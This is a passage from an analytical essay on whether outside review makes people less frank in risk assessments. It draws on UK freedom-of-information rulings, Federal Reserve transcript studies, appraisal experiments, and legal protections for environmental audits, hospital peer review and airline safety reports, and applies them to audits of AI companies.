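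Hamp had said it would be easier to explain her concerns by pointing to particular passages, so the panel questioned her about them in a closed session. They discussed fraud and hacking, commercial partners and local government. The panel reported that it saw no specific, likely effect on the drafting of any of the documents. This is the most direct British test of the prediction against the wording of a risk register, but it depended on one witness's ability to imagine how her colleagues would have written.

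In March 2016 the panel unanimously ordered the release of all three documents. It did not believe that "reasonably robust civil servants" would change how they worked because a document might come out four or six months after they wrote it. Officials also had a selfish reason to be frank, since later reviewers might criticise them for failing to warn colleagues clearly. The department had claimed only that staff might record risks differently, not that they would stop identifying them, and the panel expected competent managers to notice and correct any such change.

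Two of the panel's members had extensive experience of projects that used such registers, so their confidence deserves some weight. But softened wording can mislead an outside reader even when managers understand it, and the panel did not consider how much information such a reader would lose.

According to *Paper on Universal Credit IT programme the DWP didn’t want published* (Collins, 2016), the DWP released the documents in April 2016, four years after the requests. The panel had to judge the harm as if the DWP had released them in 2012, but officials elsewhere in government saw that a determined department could keep a risk register secret until most of it was out of date.

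### How frank the programme was in private

In November 2011 the department announced that Universal Credit was "on track and on time". In September 2012 a spokesperson told the BBC that it was on track and on budget. A year later the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, disclosed that the department had written off £34 million of IT assets and had stopped to redesign the programme. Reviews in mid-2012 had found a "fortress mentality" in the programme team and a "good news" reporting culture. By November 2015 the roll-out was about three years late.

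The team had developed a habit of reporting good news while its risk register was still secret, which supports the argument that pressure from managers can suppress candour even without an outside reader. The department argued that publication would worsen the fortress mentality, which secrecy had not prevented. This could happen, since people who feel under attack may become more defensive.

Some of the trouble came from managers who had warnings and did not act on them, as at ICI, so the audit office's findings do not show that the risk register was bland. The department had carried out most of the recommendations in the November 2011 review by April 2012, but by January 2013 it had not carried out 67% of those made during 2012.

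### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Tribunals have remained sceptical of departments that predict a chilling effect without much support. *The Data Brief*, a bulletin from the barristers' chambers 5 Essex, describes a tribunal that ordered the release of a briefing note on a meeting with a power company because the department had not argued compellingly that release would have this effect. The tribunal seemed to follow the cautious approach recommended in *Davies*, a 2019 Upper Tribunal decision.

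The Upper Tribunal case *Cabinet Office v The Information Commissioner* (2025) concerned documents about Priti Patel, who had taken a job with a communications company before seeking the advice that former ministers must ask for. The judge accepted that section 36 applied but ordered disclosure because the public interest favoured it. A London council lost in a similar way in April 2026 and had to release a management plan and a monitoring report on its funding for children with special educational needs, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Southwark must disclose SEND safety valve documents*. The council's documents are closer to a risk assessment than the Patel papers, since a frank monitoring report has to include what is going wrong.

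The Upper Tribunal's decision in *United Kingdom Research & Innovation v The Information Commissioner* (2026) concerned a request for the scores and feedback from mid-term reviews of university research-training centres. A public body needs a qualified person's opinion before it can use section 36. The judge held that tribunals must give that opinion appropriate consideration but need not defer to it. The opinion in this case was very brief and contained few reasons, so the lower tribunal could give it very limited weight. The judge sent part of the case back because the lower tribunal had misapplied a separate rule on information that outsiders supply in confidence. A public body that wants to protect its reviews may therefore do better by showing that it promised contributors confidentiality than by predicting that they will become less frank.

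The government won a case in the same month, *Cabinet Office v Information Commissioner* (2026), in the First-tier Tribunal. A requester wanted the papers of the ministerial committee that had directed the response to Covid-19, and the Commissioner had ordered the release of agendas, decisions and some committee papers, but not the minutes. An official testified that ministers argue freely only if their discussions stay private. The tribunal accepted that disclosure would do real harm to the convention that ministers argue in private and then defend decisions together. It also thought disclosure would add little, because a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence was already examining and publishing much of the material. The published decision gives no example of a minister who had spoken less freely after an earlier disclosure. The case also concerned the papers of senior politicians,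 whom the convention protects more strongly than it does the staff who compile a project's risk register.

### Why the missing evidence proves little

A department can be right that disclosure would reduce candour and still lose, because tribunals weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. The 2014 panel accepted that releasing the Universal Credit documents might cause some of the harm the department feared. In the cases where section 36 applied, the tribunals had by definition accepted that less frank advice was a realistic possibility.

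None of these decisions mentions a comparison between the registers officials wrote before a release and those they wrote afterwards. The tribunals heard from managers and former ministers and considered research that found little evidence of an effect. Interviewing officials would raise the difficulty Jacobs described, because people seldom admit that they have become less frank.

Even a careful comparison of registers could miss the change if it began after 2005. Suppose that officials who knew of ten risks wrote down nine of them before 2005, then seven once the Act took effect and any document might be released. A researcher who compared registers from before and after a release in 2016 might find seven in both and conclude that disclosure had done no harm. The release would have added little to what officials already expected, so the comparison could not measure the Act's effect.

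### Publication and confidential review

The government's project reviews come closer to a confidential audit. The Office of Government Commerce used to oversee "gateway" reviews, in which independent reviewers examined a major project and relied on candid interviews with the people running it. In a case that began in 2006, a tribunal ordered the Office to release a review of the plan for national identity cards. The NHS tribunal found no actual evidence of a chilling effect after this and other releases.

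The Major Projects Authority, part of the Cabinet Office, succeeded it in 2011 and carried out the disputed review of Universal Credit that November. Its reviewers spent five days on the programme and promised not to attribute what staff told them. Cox feared that if such reports became public, staff would hold back and reviewers would qualify their findings more heavily. But she accepted that most team members would recognise one another's views in the report even without names. Hamp had once raised a problem and the rest of her team could tell it was her. Her experience suggested that being identified did not necessarily damage trust.

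The department thus relied on frank conversations with reviewers from outside the programme. It objected to letting the public read their report, but it did not argue that the reviewers themselves made staff guarded. This suggests that experienced managers thought people could be candid with an outsider who kept their answers confidential. However, the reviewers worked for the government and had come to help the project succeed, and an AI company's staff may not see an evaluator that way.

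Journalists and political opponents can read a published risk register, but not one shown to auditors in confidence. If publishing risk registers did little to make civil servants less frank, a confidential audit should do even less, provided that the people being audited have no more to lose than the civil servants did, which may not be true. Officials on Universal Credit feared hostile headlines and distraction from their work, and the parties agreed to remove some officials' names from the released documents. An engineer at an AI company has fewer readers to worry about, but they could include a plaintiff's lawyer.

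## Studies that measured what people say when they expect to be read

None of the British tribunals saw a comparison of risk registers from before and after a release. Economists have made a similar comparison at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, where members of the interest-rate committee spoke for years without knowing their words would become public.

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets eight times a year to set a target for short-term interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 can vote at a time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over the tapes, but first they typed a nearly verbatim transcript and put a copy in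 the archive.

Most committee members learned of the transcript archive in a conference call on 15 October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, had warned Congress that members could not debate properly if their half-formed ideas would soon become public. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed still agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

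Until that autumn, nearly everyone on the committee thought they were talking only to colleagues. Afterwards they expected the public to read every word. The change came from politicians and surprised most members, so the committee did not choose a time when it had little to hide. It brought new readers but no new formal penalty, such as a fine or capital charge, whereas the German bank study varied the penalty while the reader stayed the same.

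### How often members disagreed

In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member accepted the interest rate Greenspan proposed or wanted a higher or lower one. She then compared these positions with the official votes.

| | Share disagreeing |
|---|---|
| Non-voting members, in discussion | 19.3% |
| Voting members, in discussion | 11.8% |
| Voting members, in the official vote | 7.5% |

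These are corrected figures. Meade originally reported 34% for non-voters and 28% for voters, and revised them after two other economists alerted her to the error.

The votes alone understated how much the members disagreed. Meade suggests that members may not have thought a small difference worth a formal dissent, or may have wanted to support the chairman, who had to defend the decision in Congress. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, also found widespread disagreement but few formal dissents in the committee's discussions from 1966 to 1990. Meade also cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, whose justices dissented in 40% of private conference votes but only 9% of official decisions. A published vote is therefore a poor measure of candour, and so is a risk rating without the argument behind it.

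Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, asked whether Fed committee members voiced less disagreement once they knew about the transcripts of their meetings. They first modeled how the incentive to dissent differs in public and in private for members who care about their reputations. They then found, using data from the Fed's meetings, that members did become more reluctant to dissent. Their earlier version under the same title (2004) reported this for opinions on both the interest rate and the "bias", the committee's statement of which way it was leaning on future policy.

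This supports Greenspan's warning, but a simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 has weaknesses. The economy changed over the period, as did the subjects members needed to discuss. President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. After 1993 the Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts for readability, which may have removed some short interjections. Meade wrote that the conclusions of her 2005 article still held after her figures were corrected, but she did not mention the 2008 study, which used closely related data.

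### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for two effects that could occur together. Members who expect outsiders to judge them may prepare more thoroughly, which Hansen and colleagues call discipline. They may also avoid standing out, an effect called conformity, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with everyone else.

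Both effects should be stronger for newcomers. In a standard economic model of reputation, outsiders give a person's next performance a weight of

*h* / (*H* + *h*)

where *h* is how clearly they can observe the performance and *H* is how firm their opinion of the person already is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing transcripts raises *h* from 1 to 3. For a newcomer with *H* = 1, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.75. For a veteran with *H* = 9, it rises only from 0.10 to 0.25. The newcomer has more to gain from a well-prepared speech and more to lose from a foolish remark. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, gave a plainer account when he said that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

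Hansen and colleagues therefore compared how newcomers and veterans changed after November 1993. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affected everyone at a given meeting, such as a recession. They measured experience as years working in the Federal Reserve system, and they followed 19 people from 1989 to 1997, all of whom were on the committee at the time of the change.

They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members described the state of the economy, usually after weeks of preparation, and Greenspan said little. In the second, members discussed what to do with interest rates. Greenspan spoke first and the others had to respond to his proposal, so they were less able to prepare and had a clear position to agree or disagree with.

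Hansen and colleagues counted the words, statements, questions and numbers in each member's remarks. They also used a program that sorted the vocabulary into 40 topics by finding words that tend to occur together. They used Meade's record of who had dissented to identify the topics dissenters tended to talk about, and from that estimated the chance that a given member's remarks contained no dissent. The table gives the main changes as percentages of the average before November 1993. The last column shows how much more or less newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years of experience.

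| | All members | Newcomers relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers quoted, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Statements, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of no dissent, policy discussion | −1% (not significant) | +3.5% |

Members brought more figures, made longer and more scripted speeches, and asked each other fewer questions. Relative to veterans, newcomers raised a wider range of topics than before in the economic discussion but a narrower range in the policy discussion. Hansen and colleagues interpret the wider range as discipline and the narrower range as conformity.

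In 1990 the US Supreme Court guessed that some professors would add specific examples to their tenure letters if they expected outsiders to read them. The extra numbers in the transcripts are the first measured support for that guess. A safety team that expects an auditor may likewise report more test results. But the drop in questions would worry anyone who relies on the team to find new hazards, since a colleague's idle question about contractor traffic may be how the team first notices a gap.

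The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on questions. Across all members, the estimated chance of voicing no dissent did not change significantly, but it rose by about three percentage points for newcomers relative to veterans. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Meade and Stasavage's own record of dissents, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. It also lost significance when they sorted the vocabulary into 70 topics instead of 40. Publication probably made some members less willing to disagree aloud, but the two studies leave the size of the effect uncertain.

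Hansen and colleagues also checked whether newcomers and veterans were already drifting apart before the change. They ran the same comparison on earlier meetings, as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by about 48% relative to veterans, almost exactly as much as after the real change. This time the estimate was too imprecise to be significant, and they attributed it to chance. They may be right, but the result makes the rise in that part of the meeting less convincing as evidence of discipline. The test cast less doubt on the results for the policy discussion, where the imaginary change had almost no effect on the estimated chance of dissent and newcomers appeared to use fewer numbers.

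### Did the gain outweigh the loss?

To compare the discipline and conformity effects, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence. A member scored highly if colleagues, especially influential ones, later talked about the topics that the member had raised. After the change, newcomers' influence on the whole committee at the next meeting rose by 1% to 6% relative to veterans', depending on how Hansen and colleagues measured the overlap in topics. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that newcomers' statements carried more information than before, so the discipline effect was probably at least as strong as the conformity effect.

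Influence on colleagues' later discussion is a reasonable measure of whether members contributed more to the debate, but a poor test of candour. Suppose a newcomer has a vague doubt about the housing market. Under the old rules she would have mentioned it, but now she quotes three inflation figures instead. Her influence rises because her colleagues discuss the figures at the next meeting, and nobody hears about the doubt. Hansen and colleagues say their result does not show that monetary policy improved.

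Members might also have moved their disagreements into private conversations. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan would visit each governor in the week before a meeting and explain which way he was leaning. If governors argued with him then, the transcripts could become blander while the committee stayed just as frank. Hansen and colleagues tested this by leaving out all the governors except Greenspan. The remaining members, the regional presidents, worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk privately with him, yet the results for this group were stronger. Private visits are therefore unlikely to explain the whole change, though nobody recorded members' telephone calls to each other.

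The Bank of England's rate-setters had come to argue freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues approve because members who have already done their thinking benefit from having to prepare and have less opportunity to conform. An AI company could similarly share a finished risk assessment but not the discussion that led to it. But the reviewer would then lose the messages and early drafts that let her catch an understatement.

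FOMC members differ from most people who write risk assessments. The transcripts attach a name to every remark, whereas a safety team usually writes its report together, so an unnamed engineer has less personal reputation at stake. In the policy discussion, members also had to respond to Greenspan aloud, with less chance to choose their words than people writing a report. Their readers were journalists, historians and future employers rather than one evaluator bound to secrecy. These differences suggest that a confidential audit would do less to make people conform. However, an evaluator reads the assessment within months, while the author is still in the job and the decision is still open, and the FOMC transcripts came out five years later. Committee members were also unlikely to be sued over their remarks about inflation.

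### Rating someone who will hear the result

Experiments on performance appraisal avoid some of these complications, because the researcher decides who will read or hear a judgement and already knows how good the work was. In *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002), 261 undergraduates rated a fictitious subordinate who had done a clerical task either very well or fairly badly. The students first saw the subordinate's self-rating, which affected their ratings of poor performers but not of good ones.

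A follow-up, *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), added the expectation, for some students, of having to give the subordinate feedback face to face. It also varied whether students saw the subordinate's self-rating. Expecting to give feedback and seeing a self-rating each made students more lenient towards poor work, and students who did both gave the highest ratings.

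People were therefore most lenient about bad results, which matter most in a risk assessment. An average can hide this leniency. If a team scores 20 safeguards on a 10-point scale, giving 18 sound ones an 8 and two weak ones a 3, the average is 7.5. If the team then softens only the two weak scores, raising them to 5, the average rises to just 7.7. Someone comparing averages before and after an audit would barely notice the change, even though the team had softened its judgement of every weak safeguard.

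The subordinate in these experiments resembles the colleague who built the filter and will be upset to read that it is failing. An outside auditor has no such stake in a good rating and may be glad to find a bad one. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people feel pressure from colleagues to soften their assessments than that they feel it from outsiders. The students also had no continuing relationship with the person they rated, so they probably felt less of this pressure than people who share an office.

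Letting people criticise anonymously, an apparent remedy for guarded feedback, may make their criticism less effective. *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations*, a study of feedback from employees to their managers, found that when employees chose to give negative feedback, managers changed their behaviour less if it was anonymous. The difference was smaller when the organisation required everyone to give feedback. Managers may suspect that an anonymous volunteer has a grudge, but be less suspicious of someone who was required to respond. An AI company that wants frank warnings without names might therefore do better to ask every engineer for one than to wait for volunteers.

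### When people know what the reader wants to hear

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran experiments in the 1980s on how people make decisions they will have to answer for. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), a Virginia Tech thesis, summarises his findings. People who know the view of the person they answer to move their decision towards it. They may also spend more effort rationalising a decision they have already made. People who don't know that view tend to think more carefully and in more complex ways.

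The later appraisal experiments partly support Tetlock's account. Students who saw a subordinate's self-rating knew what the subordinate would like to hear, and they moved their own ratings towards it when the work was poor. But in the 2007 experiment, students also became more lenient when they expected to give feedback and had seen no self-rating. On Tetlock's account, not knowing the subordinate's view should have made them more careful, not more lenient. The most likely explanation is that they could guess what a poor performer hoped to hear.

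On a safety team, fear of a lawsuit pushes authors towards milder wording, but a reader whose views they know can push them in either direction. If the evaluator has often said in public that AI companies understate their risks, an engineer who wants a quiet review may rate a doubtful hazard "high" when she believes it is "medium". Her manager, who wants to release the model, pulls her the other way. She might settle on a rating that neither the evaluator nor her manager will object to, and an outsider could mistake it for her honest view.

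If the person writing a risk assessment doesn't know the evaluator's opinions, that should encourage her to think the problem through. That advantage would probably fade, because after two or three published reviews the team will have a good idea of what the evaluator criticises. A company could change evaluators from time to time, but a new one would know less about its systems and so would be less likely to notice an omission.

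An assessor might also exaggerate for the sake of her reputation. Hansen and colleagues cite models in which people who are unsure of their ability go along with the group, while people who know how good they are take unusual positions to show it. Hansen and colleagues found that newcomers at the Fed conformed, but a senior safety researcher with a reputation to protect could respond to an outside reader by making her warnings more dramatic. Anyone who assumes that assessors only understate risks would mistake this for candour.

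The timing of the announcement should also matter. Suppose a team rates a risk "very low" in March and learns in June that an auditor will examine the rating. If Tetlock's finding applies, its members will look for reasons they were right. If they had known before choosing a rating, they would have had more reason to test their first impression. Regular risk reports make this difficult because the team already has an earlier rating to defend. Anthropic did revise its February rating, but it had a serious filter failure to explain. A team with only a slight new doubt would find it easier to leave the old rating unchanged.

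What the reader is checking for should also matter. In *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, Doyle distinguishes accountability that encourages people to please their reader from accountability that encourages them to be accurate. An auditor who wants accuracy could check whether a rating came true or whether the author had good grounds for it. Bank regulators can check estimates of trading losses against results that arrive every day. But an engineer who rates the risk of a catastrophe "high" will almost always see the year pass without one, and she will look like an alarmist if her company judges her by that result. If the auditor asks instead what she tested, what she found and why she drew her conclusion, she can defend a worrying rating even though nothing happened. An untested hunch would still be hard to defend, so she would need some assurance that the auditor won't hold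 it against her.

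## Whether legal protection produces franker self-assessment

An auditor can promise not to hold an honest hunch against its author, but a promise from a court or legislature is usually more reliable. In four fields in the United States, lawmakers, regulators or judges have protected people's assessments of their own work because they believed that people would otherwise look less hard for problems or describe them less plainly. If that belief is right, people with this protection should assess themselves more frankly than people without it.

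Some of the protections are secrecy rules, which keep a document away from hostile readers and so lower *p*, the chance that someone uses it against the author. Others are use restrictions, which let the authorities read the document but limit how they can punish its author, and so lower *C*. Lowering either should make the engineer in the earlier example franker.

But secrecy can also shut out anyone who might catch her understating a risk. In the earlier example, the chance that a reviewer would catch her made frankness the better choice, by 35 to 30. Suppose a secrecy law cuts *p* to 10% but also keeps out the reviewer, reducing *q*, the chance of detection, to zero. Both figures are then 10, and she has no reason to prefer frankness to silence. If a law instead halves *C* and leaves the reviewer in place, the figures are 35 and 15, and she writes frankly.

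| Field | What the law protects | From whom | The evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental audits | A company's checks on whether it obeys the law | Regulators, courts and the public | Counts of audits and of violations disclosed |
| Hospital peer review | Doctors' judgements of their colleagues | Patients who sue, and doctors who sue their reviewers | Counts of disciplinary actions |
| Airline safety reports | Employees' accounts of their own mistakes | The aviation regulator's penalties, the public and sometimes crash victims | Counts of reports |
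| Nuclear plant reports | An industry institute's reports on events at plants | The public, but not the regulator | A court's prediction |

### Environmental audits

In the early 1990s Colorado fined the brewer Coors $1.05 million over air pollution that the company had discovered by studying its own emissions. Coors's director of environmental control predicted that the fine would discourage other companies from fully assessing their operations and reporting what they found. Business groups nationwide took up the case.

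States soon began to protect such audits. According to the federal Environmental Protection Agency's list, *State Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws & Self-Disclosure Laws and Policies*, Oregon passed a privilege law in November 1993 and Minnesota an immunity law in January 1995. A privilege law typically lets a company keep its audit from regulators and the public, and bars its use in court. An immunity law typically spares the company a fine for violations it finds in an audit and discloses. Texas and Michigan had both kinds of law.

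The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these laws because it thought they hid information from the public and made enforcement harder. In 1995 it announced a policy that reduced penalties but created no privilege. If a company finds a violation through an audit, promptly discloses it and corrects it, the EPA waives the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness. It can still recover what the company gained by breaking the law. Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by putting off a new filter and would normally pay that amount plus $500,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If it meets the policy's conditions, it pays at most $200,000. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

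By the late 1990s some states had audit laws, some had policies like the EPA's and some had neither, so researchers could compare the three groups. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which provides information to state lawmakers, surveyed environmental managers at 988 factories in more than 30 states. Two EPA officials, Stoner and Miller, describe the results in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (1999).

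| | Audit law | Policy only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Factories that audited at the time of the survey | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Auditing factories that had ever disclosed a violation they found | 28% | 29% | 29% |

Auditing rose by four percentage points in the states with audit laws and by seven in the states without them. The calculation used earlier for the two safety teams gives 4 − 7 = −3, so the laws did not help auditing spread, but the difference is too small to suggest that they hindered it. Factories disclosed violations at nearly the same rate in states with and without the laws. Of the surveyed managers who knew of their state's law, 62% said it had made no difference to their audits.

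Stoner and Miller conclude that the advertised benefits of these laws "simply do not exist", but their survey does not support so strong a conclusion. Only 41% of the factories approached took part, and those with poor records may have declined. The researchers asked whether a factory had ever disclosed a violation, so some of the disclosures could have come before the law. Most factories already audited, so the laws could not have increased auditing by much. Texas and Michigan had also amended their laws in 1997 to satisfy federal requirements on enforcement and public access, so companies there could rely on less secrecy than the original laws had offered. The EPA paid for the survey, although it did not write the questions or carry out the interviews.

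Among factories that did no audits in states with neither an audit law nor an audit policy, 57% said the fear that regulators would use an audit against them was a very important reason. In states with audit laws, 47% still said so, which means their managers either did not know about the protection or did not trust it. The figure was lowest, at 36%, in states that had only a policy. Each of these percentages is based on few answers, because roughly a fifth of the factories did no audits.

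Stoner and Miller reply that the EPA had rarely used audits in enforcement, and that the fear was more perception than reality. That may be true, but people who write audits decide what to include based on what they think could happen to them, so a regulator that seldom uses audits against companies also has to convince companies that this is the case.

Inspections seem to have mattered more to companies than secrecy. Among the factories that audited, 90% said a very important reason was to measure their compliance and correct violations before an inspector found them. In an earlier national survey, run by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse in 1995, 96% of the 369 participants gave finding problems before an inspection as a motive. Managers reported these reasons themselves and may have been comfortable saying they wanted to obey the law, but wanting to correct violations before an inspector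 found them is a less flattering reason.

Two EPA campaigns combined the threat of inspection with lower penalties. In 1996 the agency's Midwestern office wrote to 22 small steel mills, offered help and reduced penalties if they audited themselves, and announced that it would inspect mills the following year. Twelve disclosed violations and paid no penalty. In Missouri, where most rock-crushing companies had failed to carry out required pollution tests, officials gave them three months to report violations. Forty-five companies did so, for 70 plants, and paid an average of about $20,000 each. The EPA then pursued those that had not reported, and the last of these cases ended in a penalty of about $400,000.

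In the engineer's terms, the EPA lowered *C* for companies that disclosed violations and raised *q* and *D* for those that didn't. EPA officials chose which successes to describe, and neither campaign had a comparison group of mills or quarries that received no letter. Still, more than half of the steel mills disclosed a violation within a couple of years, while fewer than a third of the factories in the national survey that conducted audits had ever disclosed one.

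A larger study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Turning Themselves In*, supports this reading. They used data on companies' disclosures under the EPA's policy to examine what led factories to come forward. Factories were more likely to disclose if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken action against them, or if an EPA campaign had singled them out for scrutiny. Larger factories also disclosed more. Short and Toffel found some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged disclosure, but none that privilege laws did.

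This result favours protection from punishment over secrecy, but it is based on disclosures to the regulator. One would expect privilege to have little effect on those, because it benefits a company whether or not the company discloses anything. Its supporters mainly hoped that managers would investigate more thoroughly and write down what they found, and a company could do both without disclosing any violations. A count of disclosures cannot show whether the audits a company kept to itself became more candid. The survey's count of audits is a slightly better measure, but a factory may carry out more audits without making them more candid.

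### Doctors who judge other doctors

When a hospital's doctors review a colleague's work, they have to worry about two kinds of lawsuit. A patient may want their criticisms as evidence of malpractice, as the plaintiff did in the 1970 case that began the self-critical analysis privilege. The colleague may also sue them for damaging his career. In Oregon, Timothy Patrick turned down a partnership in a clinic and set up a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic then took part in a review of his work at the town's only hospital, whose staff recommended ending his right to practise there. He sued, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which the court tripled under antitrust law.

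Benson, Benson and Stein (2016), in *Hospital Quality Improvement*, describe how American law responded to these fears. Nearly every state now has a privilege that keeps peer reviews away from patients who sue. Most states also give reviewers some immunity from lawsuits and require confidentiality outside court. A 1986 federal law protects reviewers from claims for damages if they made a reasonable effort to find the facts and treated the doctor fairly. Congress passed it after hearing testimony that the threat of lawsuits was having a "chilling effect" on peer review.

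The same law created the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals must consult before they let a new doctor practise. Hospitals must also tell the data bank about any action over competence or conduct that restricts a doctor's right to practise there for more than 30 days. Congress wanted to stop incompetent doctors from moving to another state without anyone there learning of their record.

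In *State Medical Peer Review*, Scheutzow (1999) used the Data Bank to test whether legal protection worked. She sorted the states by how strongly they protected reviewers with immunity, privilege and confidentiality, and by how heavily they penalised hospitals that failed to report disciplinary action. She compared how often hospitals in each group reported taking action. The data covered 3,328 actions, more than four-fifths of them permanent or indefinite. If fear of lawsuits held doctors back, hospitals in the most protective states should have reported more discipline.

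Legal protections did not produce franker self-assessment. According to Benson and colleagues, only a strong penalty for failing to report made a difference. This fits the environmental evidence, in which the threat of an inspection influenced companies more than a promise of secrecy did.

The finding about penalties rests on very few states, however. Scheutzow's strongest group appears to have consisted of only California, New Jersey and West Virginia. She also classed New Jersey and West Virginia as having no effective privilege, so it is hard to tell whether hospitals there reported more because they feared the penalty or for some reason connected with the weaker secrecy. Neither explanation supports the case for privilege, but three states can differ from the other 47 in many ways unrelated to law.

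She also compared states only with each other. Federal immunity already applied in all of them, so she could not compare protected reviewers with wholly unprotected ones. Extra protection may have little effect once reviewers have a reasonable amount.

The larger difficulty is that the number of reports to the Data Bank may not show how frank a hospital's reviews are. Scheutzow assumed that more peer review would lead to more reports of discipline, but she acknowledged that the best programme might spot a struggling surgeon early and retrain him before anyone had to restrict his work. Such a hospital would have very frank reviews and little to report. A hospital could also review a doctor frankly and then suspend him for 30 days, which it does not have to report. Or it could impose a penalty that it must report, and break the law by not telling the Data Bank. According to Benson and colleagues,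 the government can withdraw immunity from a hospital that persistently fails to report, but had never done so when they wrote.

Legal protection may also address the wrong fear. Scheutzow doubted that it could do much about informal retaliation, such as colleagues who stop referring patients to a doctor after a critical review. Such retaliation is part of *K*, the harm that frankness does inside the organisation, which no privilege removes. Money can also discourage frank review. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, nobody properly reviewed the heart programme at Redding Medical Center in California because of one doctor's prestige and the revenue from the programme's operations. Outside inspectors had noticed failings in the hospital's peer review, but nobody followed them up. California law made peer reviews privileged, but this did not help because the doctors were not carrying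 them out.

Benson and colleagues would abolish all the statutory protections and let anyone affected by a review challenge it. They argue that secrecy lets a committee excuse an incompetent friend or punish a competent rival. Williams (2016), in *Save Thousands of Lives Every Year*, argues for restoring the privilege. Scheutzow's figures weaken the claim that privilege produces more discipline, but they do not show that doctors would speak as plainly without it, because she compared disciplinary actions, not what reviewers wrote.

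Congress added a different kind of protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can send accounts of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects and analyses them, and a patient who sues normally cannot obtain what they sent. The patient's medical record stays available to the court. This arrangement is closer to a confidential audit than peer review is, because the assessment goes to an outside reader. Its effect on candour is also harder to test, because the Act applies in every state and the hospitals that choose to take part may have been more open from the start.

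### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Airline crews notice many errors that cause no accident, such as flying at the wrong height for a minute, and often nobody else knows about them. In 1994 American Airlines, its pilots' union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme to collect reports of such errors. It became the model for Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs).

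The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes two protections for pilots who filed reports in *In re Air Crash near Cali, Colombia On Dec. 20, 1995* (1997), one limiting punishment and the other limiting who could see the reports. A pilot who reported a minor, inadvertent violation could receive a letter of correction instead of losing his licence, and the FAA removed the letter from the public record after two years. If only the pilot knew of the violation, the FAA would try to avoid even that letter. A committee from the airline, the union and the FAA read the reports each week without the pilots' names and recommended changes in training or procedures. The airline could not reveal a pilot's identity outside the programme.

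It makes sense to give extra leniency to a pilot who is the only source. If an air traffic controller has seen a plane stray, the pilot's report adds an explanation, but the FAA could have learned of the event anyway. When nobody else noticed, the FAA relies on the pilot to report it, and the threat of detection does little to encourage reporting because *q* is close to zero.

Pilots in the programme filed some 18,000 reports on an estimated 11,000 incidents over a little more than four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Safety Plan Aims to Identify Problems Before Crashes Occur*. Many pilots were therefore willing to describe their own mistakes to their employer and their regulator at the same time, but it is unclear which protection persuaded them because the programme introduced both together.

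Two plane crashes tested how secret the reports were. In December 1995 an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali in Colombia, killing 159 people. Relatives sued and asked for the airline's documents, including 23 connected with the reporting programme. The Florida court rejected the airline's initial claim of self-critical analysis privilege, but in February 1997 it gave the programme's materials a new, qualified privilege. The relatives could still obtain a document by showing substantial need for it and undue hardship without it, so a pilot could not be certain that his report would stay secret.

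The second ruling left pilots with less protection. A Comair flight crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006 and killed 49 people. Comair tried to withhold its employees' reports, and the FAA, Southwest Airlines and a national pilots' union told the court that releasing them could undermine the programme (Claims Journal, 2008). In February 2008, Judge Forester ruled against Comair in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, KY, August 27, 2006*.

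By then federal regulations restricted what the FAA could release. Forester held that these rules did not give an airline a privilege against people who sued it, and courts in Colorado and New York had recently agreed. He also thought Comair was wrong to rely on the Cali decision, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008). Comair had to hand over the reports under a confidentiality order, so the relatives' lawyers could read them but the public could not.

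Much of the industry heard a more alarming version of the ruling. Claims Journal reported that the reports could be admitted into evidence, although the dispute was over what Comair had to give the other side before trial. The Regional Airline Association said the ruling threatened the integrity of one of the FAA's most important safety programmes, according to the trade publication AIN (2008). A pilot who read only the headlines would probably have overestimated how much *p* had risen.

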